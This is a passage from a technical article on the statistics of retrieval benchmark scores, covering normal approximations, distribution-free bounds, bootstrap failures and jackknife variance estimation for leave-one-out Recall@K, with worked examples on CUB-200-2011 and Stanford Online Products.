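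They avoid this loss by bounding the Kolmogorov distance directly. Their result covers scores that don't depend on the order of the items, and the items can come from very general spaces, including embeddings with class labels. For Recall@K with K, the dimension and σ² fixed, their bound also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### Do real benchmarks meet the conditions?

Most retrieval benchmarks don't have independent items, because their builders sample whole classes rather than single images. Chatterjee's general theorem can still apply if each class, such as all the photographs of one bird species, is treated as one item. The relevant sample size is then the number of classes, which is 11,316 for Stanford Online Products but only 100 for CUB-200-2011. Each bird species can affect the results of many others, so most pairs of the 100 classes could interact, which would make the theorem's bound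 useless. The argument for normality is therefore much weaker for CUB-200-2011 than for Stanford Online Products, even though the bird test set has almost 6,000 images.

The bound has σ² and σ³ in its denominators, so it fails if the variance σ² approaches zero. Lachièze-Rey and Peccati give a way to rule this out. Let h(x) be n times the shift in the expected score from fixing one item at x and redrawing all the others. This shift includes both the success of the item's own query and the item's effect on other queries. Their inequality implies that σ² is at least the average of h(x)² over items.

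For example, if half the items have h = 0.1 and the other half have h = −0.1, σ² is at least 0.01 at every sample size. In any realistic benchmark, some items are harder to match than others, so the condition should hold unless the items' effects on other queries happen to cancel out these differences. The inequality gives only a lower limit. If classes were assigned by fair coin flips, h would be zero for every item, but the score would still vary.

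The dimension must be small, because the number of cones, α, grows exponentially with it. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) shows that α is at most 5^d. It is also at least 2^d, because a 60° cone covers at most 1/2^d of all directions. For the factor α³/√n to fall below 1, n must exceed α⁶, which is at least about 10¹⁸ items in 10 dimensions and 10²³¹ in 128 dimensions. These figures leave out C and the terms with K and σ.

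Using actual neighbour counts instead of the cone bound tightens the result, but not enough to make it useful. If no item in Stanford Online Products is the nearest neighbour of more than 20 others, before or after a replacement, then B = 41. If also D = 101 and σ² = 0.2, the first term of the general bound for the 60,502 images is about 3,450 times C. The Wasserstein distance between any standardised variable and the normal is at most about 1.8, so the bound is uninformative unless C is tiny.

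Chatterjee's theorem therefore proves a result about the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the normal approximation is accurate for any existing benchmark. The bound covers the worst case for how interactions combine, so the actual distance from a normal distribution may be far smaller, but an evaluator needs other evidence, such as simulated or resampled test sets, to show that it is.

### Mean average precision

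The theorem doesn't cover mean average precision without a cutoff, because each result depends on the whole ranking. Setting K = n − 1 would satisfy the definition of a nearest-neighbour result, but K⁴/√n would then grow roughly as n^3.5.

The score may still be normal. The replacement method needs each replacement to have a small effect on the score and T to hardly vary, but it doesn't need results to be local. A replacement might slightly change nearly every query's average precision, and the total effect could still be small. Someone would have to bound these changes, and the interactions between them, for each metric. MAP@R with small classes is closer to Recall@K, but it needs a similar argument because of its links through class size.

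### When the score isn't normal

Benchmark scores are not normally distributed if a single random event can change a large share of the results. Suppose a language model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, but in one evaluation out of ten the grading program misreads the model's answer format and the expected score falls to 50%. Scores from repeated evaluations then form two separate groups, near 70% and 50%, with an overall mean of 68% and a standard deviation of about 6.2 points.

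Even with this correct standard error, the interval of the score ± 12.1 points covers the mean only 90% of the time, because it misses whenever the grader fails. Adding questions would make each group narrower but wouldn't bring the groups closer together. In Chatterjee's bound, the grader is one more random input, and replacing it can move the score by 20 points at any sample size. The sum of E|Δⱼ|³ therefore doesn't become small relative to σ³.

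The normal approximation can also fail when the questions come from only a few clusters. Suppose a benchmark has 250 questions about each of four documents, and the model independently has a 70% chance of getting all of a document's questions right and otherwise gets them all wrong. The score can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and it is 100% for 0.7⁴ = 24% of such benchmarks. Adding more questions about each document doesn't change these probabilities. With weaker correlation the score can take more values, but with many questions per document the shape of its distribution still depends on how the four document averages are distributed. The score will be approximately normal if those averages are, but the central limit theorem gives no reason to expect them to be.

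Near-perfect scores are a problem even without dependence. If a system fails on three queries on average, regardless of the total number n, the variance of the score is about 3/n² and σ² is about 3/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The number of failures then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. This distribution is skewed, with a 5% chance of no failures. Chatterjee's survey credits Chen with a 1975 version of Stein's method for this distribution.

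In leave-one-out retrieval, even the Poisson distribution may be wrong for the number of failures. Two mutual nearest neighbours of different classes both fail, so failures can come in pairs. If all failures came in pairs, an average of three failures would mean an average of 1.5 failing pairs, and the chance of a perfect score would be 22%, compared with 5% for independent failures.

### Normal scores with the wrong standard error

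None of these failures occurs in an ordinary large test set with local dependence and a score well below 100%, but the naive interval can still be too narrow. *A nearest neighbor estimate of a regression functional* (Devroye, Györfi and colleagues, 2017) proves a central limit theorem that gives the extra variance explicitly. It uses n independent queries and a separate gallery of n independent items, both newly drawn. The estimate multiplies each query's label by the label of its nearest gallery item and averages the products. If the two classes have labels +1 and −1, a product is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so the average equals 2 × Recall@1 − 1.

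In any fixed dimension, the average is approximately normal with variance (σ₁² + σ₂²)/n if the items have a density and σ₁² isn't zero. With two classes, σ₁² is the naive variance of a single product. The term σ₂² arises because queries with the same nearest gallery item have correlated results. It equals a·E[m²(1 − m²)], where m is the difference between the two classes' shares at an item's location. The factor a is between 1 and 2 in every dimension and, in large samples, is the average number of other queries that share a query's nearest gallery item.

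Suppose that one class or the other makes up 90% of the items in every region, so that m is 0.8 or −0.8. Then σ₁² is 0.59 and σ₂² is between 0.23 and 0.46. For new test sets, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 1.18 to 1.33, so nominal 95% intervals have about 86% to 90% coverage.

Leave-one-out retrieval creates more links between queries. The effect can be calculated exactly for many items on a line, with the same 90% shares and K = 1. A query succeeds with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the naive variance of one result is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. If two queries have exactly one item in common, both succeed only when all three items have the same class, which has probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73. Their covariance is 0.73 − 0.82² = 0.0576. The table adds up the contributions to σ².

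| Source of variance | Number per query, on average | Variance or covariance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query's own result | 1 | 0.1476 | 0.1476 |
| Queries that are its mutual nearest neighbour | 2/3 | 0.1476 | 0.0984 |
| Queries with the same nearest neighbour | 1/2 | 0.0576 | 0.0288 |
| Queries linked in one direction only | 2/3 | 0.0576 | 0.0384 |
| Total | | | 0.3132 |

The total is 2.12 times the naive variance. In higher dimensions the numbers of links differ, and hubs can add many more. For example, an item that is the nearest neighbour of 50 queries creates 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of queries that share a nearest neighbour.

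On the line, Chatterjee's conditions hold and the score approaches a normal distribution. With 10,000 items, its standard error is 0.56 percentage points, while the naive formula gives 0.38. A nominal 95% interval built from the naive figure covers the expected score about 82% of the time. A larger test set doesn't improve this coverage, because the two standard errors shrink at the same rate.

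## What can be guaranteed for a finite test set?

The central limit theorem describes what happens as a test set grows, and the error term in Chatterjee's theorem is too large to show that any existing benchmark is big enough for the normal approximation. A generalisation bound limits how far the measured score is likely to be from the success rate on new queries. It holds for every number of items n and doesn't require the score to be normal. The bounds for nearest-neighbour rules are also distribution-free, meaning they hold for any distribution of embeddings and classes, provided the items are independent draws. Intervals built from them are wide because they have to allow for the worst distribution.

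### Independent queries

Hoeffding's inequality shows what a guarantee costs when results are independent. For n independent results between 0 and 1 with expected average μ,

P(|x̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a 95% half-width of about 1.36/√n. Hoeffding's interval is therefore 39% wider than the naive one at a score of 50%, where the naive half-width is 0.98/√n. For 5,924 independent queries, the number of test images in CUB-200-2011, the half-width is 1.8 percentage points instead of 1.3. For 60,502, the number in Stanford Online Products, it is 0.6 points instead of 0.4. The difference is larger near 0% or 100%, because only the naive interval shrinks there.

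Hoeffding's inequality applies directly when the gallery is separate and fixed and the queries are independent. If an evaluator splits a single collection into queries and gallery, as described earlier, the guaranteed half-widths are 2.5 points for the bird images and 0.8 for the products, regardless of the number of dimensions or hubs. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, remark that people rarely have extra labelled items to test on, and that anyone who did would add them to the data. Leave-one-out evaluation uses every item as both a query and a gallery item, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

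### A bound on the mean squared difference

Let R̂ be the leave-one-out score, and let R be the success rate of new queries that search all n items of the test set. Both depend on which items happen to be in the test set. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, proved that the mean squared difference between them is at most a constant divided by n for any classifier that uses only an item's K nearest labelled neighbours. Devroye and Wagner give a simple version of the bound:

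E[(R̂ − R)²] ≤ (1 + 6K)/n.

The proof expands the square into E[R̂²] − 2E[R̂R] + E[R²]. Each of these expectations is the probability that two different queries both succeed, apart from a contribution of at most 1/n from pairing an item with itself. Both queries are test items in E[R̂²], one is a test item and the other is new in E[R̂R], and both are new in E[R²]. If the two queries searched the same gallery in all three cases, the three probabilities would be equal and cancel.

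The galleries differ by only a few items. Converting one case into another takes six steps, each of which adds or removes one gallery item for one query. A step can change the query's result only if that item is among the query's K nearest. By symmetry, each of the n gallery items is equally likely to be among them, so the probability is K/n. The six steps together contribute at most 6K/n, which gives the bound. The argument does not depend on the dimension or on how unequal the neighbour counts are.

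By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that R̂ and R differ by ε or more is at most E[(R̂ − R)²]/ε², so the result above gives a 95% interval with half-width √(20(1 + 6K)/n). With K = 1, the half-width is 15.4 points for CUB-200-2011 and 4.8 points for Stanford Online Products. Both are about 12 times the naive half-width at a score of 50%. A half-width of one point would require 1.4 million images with K = 1, compared with about 18,400 independent queries under Hoeffding's inequality.

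The guarantee is that in at least 95% of repeated draws of the test set, the interval around R̂ contains the success rate R for that draw's gallery. Devroye and Wagner point out that no such probability statement is possible once the data are fixed, because R̂ and R are then both fixed numbers.

### From classification error to Recall@K

The bound applies directly at K = 1, since Recall@1 is one minus the leave-one-out error of the nearest-neighbour classifier. It also holds for larger K, even though Recall@K isn't the accuracy of a classifier that takes a vote, because the proof only requires results of 0 or 1 that depend on the query, its class and its K nearest items. Duplicate images violate a condition of Chatterjee's theorem but are allowed here, because Devroye and Wagner break ties using a random number attached to each item.

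Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, extend the mean-square argument to any bounded measure of error. Recall@K fits their setting if we treat the list of the K neighbours' classes as the prediction and count an error when the query's class isn't on the list. They state a bound with half the constant, (1 + 6K)/(2n), which would make the half-widths above smaller by a factor of 1.4.

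The factor K/n is pessimistic for Recall@K when K is large. Removing an item that is among a query's K nearest changes the result in only two situations: the item was the only correct match among the K, or there was no correct match among them and the next item in the ranking is one. The probability of a change is therefore at most

[p₁ + K × (Recall@(K+1) − Recall@K)]/n,

where p₁ is the share of queries with exactly one correct match among their K nearest, and all three quantities are expected values. Suppose that K = 10, p₁ is 20% and recall rises by half a point from K = 10 to K = 11. The expression in brackets is 0.2 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.25, so the mean-square bound falls from 61/n to 2.5/n. The half-width for CUB-200-2011 falls from 45 points to 9. An evaluator would have to estimate these quantities from the test set, though, so the smaller interval isn't a strict guarantee.

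### The exponential bound

Chebyshev's inequality is wasteful at high confidence levels. Going from 95% to 99% multiplies its half-width by 2.24, compared with 1.20 for Hoeffding's. Devroye and Wagner's main result is a bound that decreases exponentially with n, as Hoeffding's does:

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−nε²/18) + 6e^(−nε³/(108K(2 + γ_d))).

Here γ_d is the kissing number introduced earlier, the largest number of distinct points in d dimensions that can share a nearest neighbour (6 in the plane).

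The proof imagines m extra items and moves from R to R̂ in five steps. For K = 1 they are as follows.

1. Replace R by the success rate of the m extra queries against the original n items. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference.
2. Let the extra queries search one another as well as the original items. Few results change, because each extra item can be the nearest neighbour of at most γ_d + 2 others. (The 2 allows for ties.)
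3. Replace the score of the extra queries by the leave-one-out score of all n + m items. The extra queries are a random sample from the combined set, so a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sampling without replacement applies.
4. Replace the combined score by the score of the original n queries, for the same reason.
5. Remove the extra items from the gallery, which leaves R̂. At most m(γ_d + 2) of the n results change.

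Devroye and Wagner choose m = nε/(6(γ_d + 2)) so that the last step changes the score by at most ε/6. If one item can affect many results, m has to be small, and the comparisons that rely on the extra queries become less precise. Hoeffding's exponent contains mε², so substituting this m introduces γ_d and turns ε² into ε³. The steps use the same property of the results as before, so the bound also applies to Recall@K.

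The constants make the bound weak at benchmark sizes. For K = 1 in only two dimensions, the 95% half-width is 89 points for CUB-200-2011, so the interval around a score of 50% includes every possible score. For Stanford Online Products, the half-width is 41 points, and the same interval runs from 9% to 91%. The mean-square bound is tighter for Stanford Online Products at every confidence level up to 99.9%.

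In eight dimensions γ_d is 240, and the half-width exceeds 100 points for both test sets. In 24 dimensions, a half-width of five points would take about 800 billion images. Devroye and Wagner didn't know whether an exponential bound for leave-one-out error has to depend on the dimension.

Later work derived exponential bounds from stability, a measure of how much a method's output changes when one item is removed. Bousquet and Elisseeff require the change to be small for every dataset and every item. Results of 0 and 1 don't meet this requirement, because the largest possible change is either 0 or 1. *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for L_q Stable Learning Rules* (Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, 2019) uses a weaker condition on the typical size of the change, which depends on the data distribution and is easier to compute. Its worked example is ridge regression, so someone would still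 have to calculate the constants for retrieval.

### Hubs and new test sets

The bounds so far compare the score with the success rate of new queries against the same gallery. If we instead compare the score with its expected value over new test sets, no useful bound can hold for every distribution in every dimension.

A construction that Devroye and Wagner used for a different estimate shows why. With probability 1/n, each item is red and lies at a central point. Otherwise it is blue and lies at one of 2n outer points, each at distance 1 from the centre and in a direction perpendicular to all the others. Any two outer points are √2 apart, so each outer point is closer to the centre than to any other outer point.

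In about 37% of test sets, no item lands on the centre, so all the items are blue and Recall@1 is 100%. In the remaining 63%, the red item at the centre is a hub, and a blue query succeeds only if another item occupies the same outer point, which happens for about 39% of the queries. The score is therefore about 100% or about 39%, with a standard deviation of 29 points, however large n is. (The dimension grows with the test set, as 2n.) The mean-square bound still holds because new queries against the same gallery are affected by the same hub, if there is one.

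The Efron–Stein inequality gives a bound for new test sets in which hubs appear explicitly. Let F be any quantity calculated from n independent items, and let F⁽ʲ⁾ be its value after an independent draw replaces item j. In the form that Bousquet and Elisseeff credit to Steele,

Var(F) ≤ ½ Σ E[(F − F⁽ʲ⁾)²].

Half of E[(F − F⁽ʲ⁾)²] is the average variance of F when only item j is redrawn. A variance is at most the mean squared distance from any fixed number, so we can replace this term with the upper bound E[(F − F₋ⱼ)²], where F₋ⱼ is any quantity that doesn't depend on item j.

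For F = R̂, calculate F₋ⱼ by removing item j from the gallery and counting its own query as ½. The item's own result then changes by ½. The only other results that can change are those of the Nⱼ queries that had j among their K nearest, where Nⱼ is the neighbour count of item j. The total change in the score is at most (½ + Nⱼ)/n. The average neighbour count is K, so squaring and adding up over the items gives

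Var(R̂) ≤ (¼ + K + E[N²])/n,

where E[N²] is the mean squared neighbour count. The average count is the same with and without hubs, but the mean square isn't. If an item's neighbour count followed a Poisson distribution, E[N²] would be K + K², or 30 at K = 5. Salvy and colleagues' largest figure for that K was an average count of about 83 among the top 1% of items. Those items alone contribute 0.01 × 83², or about 69, and the total is at least 86. The bound on the standard error is then at least 1.6 times as large as it would be in the Poisson case.

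The table compares 95% half-widths in percentage points for K = 1. The two Efron–Stein rows use Chebyshev's inequality. The mean squared count is 2 in the Poisson case and would be about 10 if 1% of the items had counts near 30.

| Method | Target | CUB-200-2011 | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive interval at a score of 50% | Assumes independence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Hoeffding | Assumes independence | 1.8 | 0.6 |
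| Mean-square bound with Chebyshev | New queries, same gallery | 15.4 | 4.8 |
| Exponential bound, two dimensions | New queries, same gallery | 89 | 41 |
| Efron–Stein, E[N²] = 2 | New test sets | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| Efron–Stein, E[N²] = 10 | New test sets | 19.5 | 6.1 |
| McDiarmid, two dimensions | New test sets | 23 | 7.2 |

The last row uses McDiarmid's inequality, an exponential bound based on the largest change in the score that replacing one item can cause. Here that change is at most (1 + 2Kγ_d)/n, so the half-width is 1 + 2Kγ_d times Hoeffding's. This factor is 13 in two dimensions and 481 in eight, where the bound is useless for both test sets.

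For items on a line, E[N²] is 1.5 at K = 1, so the Efron–Stein bound on n times the variance is 2.75. The exact value in the earlier example was 0.313, so the bound on the standard error is about three times too large. Using Chebyshev's inequality instead of the normal approximation widens the interval by a further factor of 2.3. Much of the slack in the variance bound comes from assuming that removing an item changes the result of every query that had it as a neighbour. Many queries actually keep their result because the next neighbour has the same class, and some of the changes that do occur cancel out. The jackknife estimate of the standard error uses the actual changes instead.

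E[N²] is also hard to estimate reliably, because it is an average over all possible test sets and an evaluator usually has only one. The evaluator can use the squared neighbour counts in that set, but the set may not contain a rare hub. In the construction above, 37% of test sets contain no central item, and an evaluator cannot tell from their neighbour counts that the score could fall to 39%. A strict guarantee therefore has to use the geometric limit. If no item can have a count above Kγ_d, then E[N²] is at most K²γ_d. For K = 1, this gives half-widths of 15.6 and 4.9 points in two dimensions, and 90 and 28 points in eight dimensions.

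### Improvements and limits for larger K

Celisse and Mary-Huard's *Theoretical analysis of cross-validation* studies leave-p-out estimates, which remove p items at a time and average over all possible choices. Its bounds are smallest at p = 1, which supports using leave-one-out to estimate a classifier's error. The paper also improves how the bounds depend on K for a majority vote between two classes.

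An extra neighbour changes a majority vote only if the vote is almost tied, which is less likely when many neighbours vote. Devroye and Wagner used this to replace the numerator 1 + 6K in the mean-square bound with about 1 + 9.6√K, and Celisse and Mary-Huard reduce the 9.6 to about 8.0. At K = 10 the three numerators are 61, 31 and 26, but at K = 1 the original is still the smallest, at 7. These improvements don't apply to Recall@K with K above 1, because it involves no vote.

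Celisse and Mary-Huard bound the variance of the leave-one-out error at order K^(3/2)/n, where the earlier argument from McDiarmid's inequality gave K²/n. They too start from an Efron–Stein inequality, but they limit the neighbour counts by a geometric constant that they put at roughly 4.8^d − 1, which is about 6.5 million in 10 dimensions. They advise against using their bounds as confidence intervals in practice because of this constant and because they did not try to optimise the other numerical factors.

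Their lower bounds show that some of the dependence on K is unavoidable. Suppose class labels are fair coin flips, n is even and the classifier takes a vote among all n − 1 other items. Any prediction for a new item has an error rate of 50%. But if the test set contains equal numbers of both labels, removing any item leaves a majority for the opposite label, so every leave-one-out prediction is wrong. With 100 items, the labels split equally 8% of the time. Celisse and Mary-Huard credit this example to Devroye and Wagner and use it to prove that the mean squared difference is at least 0.07/√n. So no distribution-free bound can shrink as 1/n at every K, and the order √K/n is correct when K is close to n.

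This lower bound has little bearing on retrieval. Recall@K is always 100% when K = n − 1 and every class has at least two items. For K = 1, the result does not rule out a constant much smaller than 7.

### When the builder draws whole classes

All the bounds for leave-one-out scores assume that items are independent draws from one population. If a benchmark builder instead draws classes and then collects images of each, the success rate of new queries against the same gallery is not a sensible target for claims about new classes. A photograph of a newly drawn bird species has no correct match in the gallery, so its query always fails.

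An evaluator can keep the species fixed and consider new photographs of them. The Efron–Stein inequality requires independence but not identical distributions, so the bound with neighbour counts still holds if the photographs of each species are independent. The resulting interval applies only to the 100 species in the test set.

For new species, the inequality has to treat a whole class as one item. Suppose there are C classes with m images each. Let M be the number of queries from other classes that have at least one image of a given class among their K nearest. Removing that class affects its own m queries and at most M others, so the earlier argument gives

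Var(R̂) ≤ (1/C) E[(½ + M/m)²].

At K = 1, each failed query has one wrong nearest neighbour, so the average of M/m over the classes is 1 − Recall@1. If Recall@1 is 70% and every class attracts the same number of wrong matches, M/m is 0.3 and the variance is at most 0.64/C. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a half-width of 3.4 points for the 11,316 classes of Stanford Online Products, almost the same as in the item-level calculation without hubs. For the 100 species of CUB-200-2011, the half-width is 36 points, compared with 10.5 in the item-level calculation.

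The bound is even larger if a few species receive most of the wrong matches, because M/m is squared. If 10 of the 100 species received all the wrong matches in equal shares, M/m would be 3 for each of those species and 0 for the rest, and the half-width would be 54 points.

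## How can the standard error be estimated from a single test set?

The guaranteed bounds are too wide to serve as error bars. For a narrower interval, an evaluator has to estimate the score's variance from the one test set at hand. The evaluator can use the stored per-query results, and can also use the embeddings and classes to recompute the score after adding or removing items.

### Resampling stored results

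The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, imitates collecting new data by drawing from the data already collected. In its simplest form, a program draws n results at random, with replacement, from the n stored results, averages them, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the averages is the bootstrap standard error.

The draws are independent by construction, so for results of 0 and 1 with mean x̄, the average of a resample has variance x̄(1 − x̄)/n, the square of the naive standard error. With 700 successes in 1,000 queries, the method gives a standard error of 1.45 percentage points, even if the queries are 500 pairs of mutual nearest neighbours with identical results and the correct figure is 2.05 points.

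Resampling the stored per-query results works when the queries are independent and the gallery is separate and fixed, but the naive formula is already correct in that case. In leave-one-out retrieval, resampling them only reproduces the naive formula's error.

### Resampling items and searching again

The program could instead draw n items with replacement, treat them as a new test set and search again. Some items would then occur more than once, so this may not account for dependence even though it recomputes the neighbours.

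Take one query in the resample. Each of the other n − 1 draws picks the same item with probability 1/n, so the probability that none of them does is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which approaches 1/e, or 0.368. The other 63.2% of queries have a copy of themselves in the gallery. The copy is at distance zero and has the right class, so these queries always succeed. If queries without a copy succeed at rate r, the expected score is

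0.632 + 0.368r.

With r = 0.60, resampling raises a recall of 0.60 to 0.853. r can differ from the original recall because the resampled gallery contains only about 63% of the distinct items. At larger K, copies of one wrong item can also fill several of the K places. But even r = 0.50 would give a score of 0.82. In a large test set, nearly all the resampled scores would be far above the original. Adding items wouldn't help, because the share of queries with a copy would stay at 63%.

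Resampling whole classes can draw the same bird species more than once, and both ways of labelling the copies distort Recall@1. If the copies count as the same species, queries again match their own copies. If they count as different species, the nearest neighbour of every duplicated query is a wrong match. A Recall@1 of 0.60 then falls to about 0.368 × 0.60 = 0.22, where 0.368 is the approximate share of queries whose species is drawn only once.

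Economists encountered a related problem in studies of treatment effects. A matching estimator compares each treated person with the most similar untreated person and averages the differences in outcome. The treated people act as queries and the untreated people as the gallery. Abadie and Imbens (2006), in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators*, analysed a case with one background characteristic and one match per person. The estimator is unbiased and approximately normal, but the bootstrap variance does not approach the true variance as the sample grows. Instead, it is 1.74 times the true variance when treated people are few compared with untreated people, 1.19 times when the groups are equal, and 0.83 times when treated people are far more numerous. In simulations with 100 people in each group, nominal 95% intervals had about 97% coverage.

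A treated person can't match their own copy in this setting, because the copy is also treated. Preventing a retrieval query from matching its own copies would therefore remove the jump from 0.60 to 0.85 but wouldn't guarantee the right variance, because repeated gallery items would still change how often each item serves as a neighbour.

Lin and Han (2024), in *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators*, show that the bootstrap works for matching if the number of matches per person grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size, but not too fast. Each person's comparison is then an average over many matches, so a few repeats matter little. This result doesn't justify using the bootstrap for Recall@K, because K is usually small and fixed, and a query succeeds as soon as its own copy appears, however large K is.

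The bootstrap can also fail when each item affects only a few results. *Asymptotics of the Empirical Bootstrap Method Beyond Asymptotic Normality* (Austern and Syrgkanis, 2020) gives an example with n random points on an interval of length 1, where the statistic counts the points with no other point within 1/n. Moving one point has little effect on the count. In large samples, about 13.5% of the original points are isolated in this sense, but only 10.4% of the points in a bootstrap sample are, because most points in a bootstrap sample have a copy at distance zero.

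One possible fix is a smoothed bootstrap, which estimates the density of the data and draws new points from it, so that no point repeats exactly. *Bootstrapping Persistent Betti Numbers and Other Stabilizing Statistics* (2020) proves that this works for a class of local statistics when the data have a density; its main case is counts of topological features. For retrieval, the method would have to estimate a density in hundreds of dimensions from a few thousand images. Adding a little noise to the repeated points in an ordinary bootstrap isn't a substitute, because a point's copy remains its nearest neighbour unless the noise is about as large as the distances between different items.

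*Consistency of the bootstrap for asymptotically linear estimators based on machine learning* (Tang and Westling, 2024) describes the same problem for models tuned by cross-validation, where copies of one observation can land in both the training and the test data. Besides smoothing, Tang and Westling discuss keeping the part of the procedure that was fitted to the original data fixed. In retrieval, that means keeping each query's original neighbours, which is the first method again and gives the naive standard error.

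### Subsampling without replacement

A subsample of b different items contains no copies. The program draws many such subsamples from the full test set of n items, computes the leave-one-out score of each, and multiplies the variance of these scores by b/(n − b). This factor corrects for two effects. A score on b items varies more than a score on n items, but subsamples of one test set overlap, so their scores vary less than scores on independent sets would. When results are independent, the corrected variance equals the naive variance.

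The target is the expected score over new test sets. Abadie and Imbens recommend subsampling as a valid method for matching estimators. In the theory behind subsampling, the subsample size b grows while b/n shrinks towards zero, where n is the number of items in the full test set. The theory assumes that b times the score's variance on b items is close to n times its variance on n items.

Retrieval benchmarks can break this assumption because the subsample is also the gallery. A product with five photographs gives each query four correct matches. A 10% subsample of Stanford Online Products would keep at least one of the four with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%, so recall on such products couldn't be much above 34%, even for a perfect model. The variance of that score is largely unrelated to the variance of the full-benchmark score. Subsampling whole classes keeps the correct matches but removes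 wrong neighbours, which raises the score.

Drawing a small number b of items with replacement has the same problem, but more severely. The expected number of repeated pairs is about b²/(2n), so b must be well below √n to avoid copies. For the 5,924 images of CUB-200-2011, √n is 77, less than one image for each of the 100 species.

### Deleting one item

The gallery changes least when the subsample leaves out a single item. This is the jackknife. Let S₋ⱼ be the leave-one-out score of the n − 1 items that remain after deleting item j, and let S̄ be the average of these n scores. The jackknife variance is

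V_J = ((n − 1)/n) Σ (S₋ⱼ − S̄)²,

and its square root is the standard error. The formula is the subsampling formula with b = n − 1, applied to all n possible subsamples. Its target is the expected score over new test sets, with items as the sampling unit.

Write xᵢ for the result of query i and xᵢ₍₋ⱼ₎ for the result after deleting item j. Define the adjusted result of item j as

Aⱼ = xⱼ + Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₍₋ⱼ₎),

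where the sum runs over the queries that have j among their K nearest neighbours. The first term is the item's own success or failure. The sum is the number of other queries that succeed because j is present, minus the number that fail because of it. Since S₋ⱼ = (ΣA-free total)/(n − 1), with that total equal to nS − Aⱼ for a full score S, the jackknife variance becomes

V_J = Σ (Aⱼ − Ā)² / (n(n − 1)).

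This is the usual formula for the variance of a mean, with adjusted results in place of the stored ones.

The six items from the earlier example, before item b moved, show the difference at K = 1. Items a and b are red, at positions 0 and 1. Items c and d are blue, at 4 and 6. Item e is red, at 10, and item f is blue, at 15. Recall@1 is 4/6.

| Deleted item | Own result | Effect on other queries | Adjusted result | Score without it |
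|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | +1 (b succeeds because of a) | 2 | 2/5 |
| b | 1 | +1 (a succeeds because of b) | 2 | 2/5 |
| c | 1 | +1 (d succeeds because of c) | 2 | 2/5 |
| d | 1 | +1 (c succeeds because of d) | 2 | 2/5 |
| e | 0 | −1 (f fails because of e) | −1 | 5/5 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/5 |

Item d is also the nearest neighbour of e, but deleting d doesn't change the result for e, because its next neighbour is f, which is also blue. The adjusted results have mean 7/6, and their squared deviations add up to 8.83. The jackknife variance is 8.83/30 = 0.294, so the standard error is 0.54. The naive standard error is √(0.667 × 0.333/6) = 0.19. Six items are far too few for either standard error to give a useful interval, but the calculation is the same for a test set of 60,000 items.

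The jackknife needs only one search, which stores the K + 1 nearest neighbours of every item. Deleting item j changes the results only for queries that had j among their K nearest, and for each of these the next neighbour moves up one place. The n lists of K nearest neighbours have nK entries in total, so the whole calculation takes nK such updates. For Recall@1 on Stanford Online Products, that means 60,502 updates instead of 60,502 complete evaluations.

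### Why the jackknife is too large

The Efron–Stein inequality, which gave the bound with neighbour counts, comes from *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*. In that paper, Efron and Stein (1981) proved that the sum Σ (S₋ⱼ − S̄)² is, on average, at least the variance of the score on n − 1 independent items. Their proof splits the variance into parts due to single items, interactions between pairs, interactions among triples, and so on. The jackknife counts a pair's part twice, because deleting either item removes it, and a triple's part three times.

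A plain average of independent results would have no interactions and no bias. In nearest-neighbour retrieval, interactions don't disappear as the test set grows, because a query's success depends on at least two items and on which others lie nearby. The bias can be calculated exactly for the earlier example of many items on a line, where one class or the other makes up 90% of every region and K = 1. The true variance of the score is 0.313/n, while the naive formula gives 0.148/n.

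In this example, the jackknife variance approaches the variance of one adjusted result, divided by n. An item's own result contributes 0.148 to the variance of the adjusted result, and the changes in other queries' results contribute 0.180. Covariances between the item's own result and those changes add 0.130. The last 0.036 comes from covariances between the changes when an item is the nearest neighbour of two queries. The total is 0.493, or 1.57 times the true value.

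With 10,000 items, the jackknife standard error is 0.70 points, compared with a true value of 0.56, and nominal 95% intervals cover the expected score about 98.6% of the time. This overestimate is conservative, but adding items won't remove it. On a line, the factor of 1.57 falls to 1.33 when nearly all queries succeed and rises to 2.73 when the classes are assigned by fair coin flips. The factor would differ for real embeddings with hubs, and no general value is known.

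The bias does vanish in some other kinds of data. *On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife* (2020) deletes one node of a network at a time and recomputes a statistic. When the statistic is the density of links, the average jackknife estimate of the variance approaches the true variance as the network grows. Deleting a node only removes links, whereas deleting an item from a nearest-neighbour search also links every query that relied on it to another item, whose class then affects the result.

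*A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation* (Shao and Wu, 1989) relates how well the jackknife works to how smooth the statistic is. Deleting one observation at a time works for smooth statistics but gives inconsistent variance estimates for others, such as the median. For those, the number of deleted observations has to grow with the sample size. In retrieval, deleting more items also reduces the overcounting. If a share f of the items remains, the part of the variance due to k items jointly is counted 1 + f + … + f^(k−1) times, which is always less than 2 when half the items are deleted. But removing half the gallery changes the retrieval task, so an evaluator has to weigh that change against the jackknife's bias.

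### Deleting one class

Everything above treats items as independent draws. For a claim about new classes, such as new bird species or new products, the program should delete one whole class at a time, recompute the score on the remaining classes, and use the jackknife formula with the number of classes, C, in place of n. Each deletion removes all of a class's queries together and takes its items out of the gallery for the other queries, so the estimate includes both the correlation within a class and the class's effect on other classes' results.

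That effect has only one direction. Images of a given class are wrong matches for every query from another class, so deleting them can turn other classes' failures into successes but never the reverse. Suppose all classes have m images. Let r_c be the recall of queries from class c, and let d_c be the number of queries from other classes that fail only because class c is present, divided by m. The jackknife standard error is then

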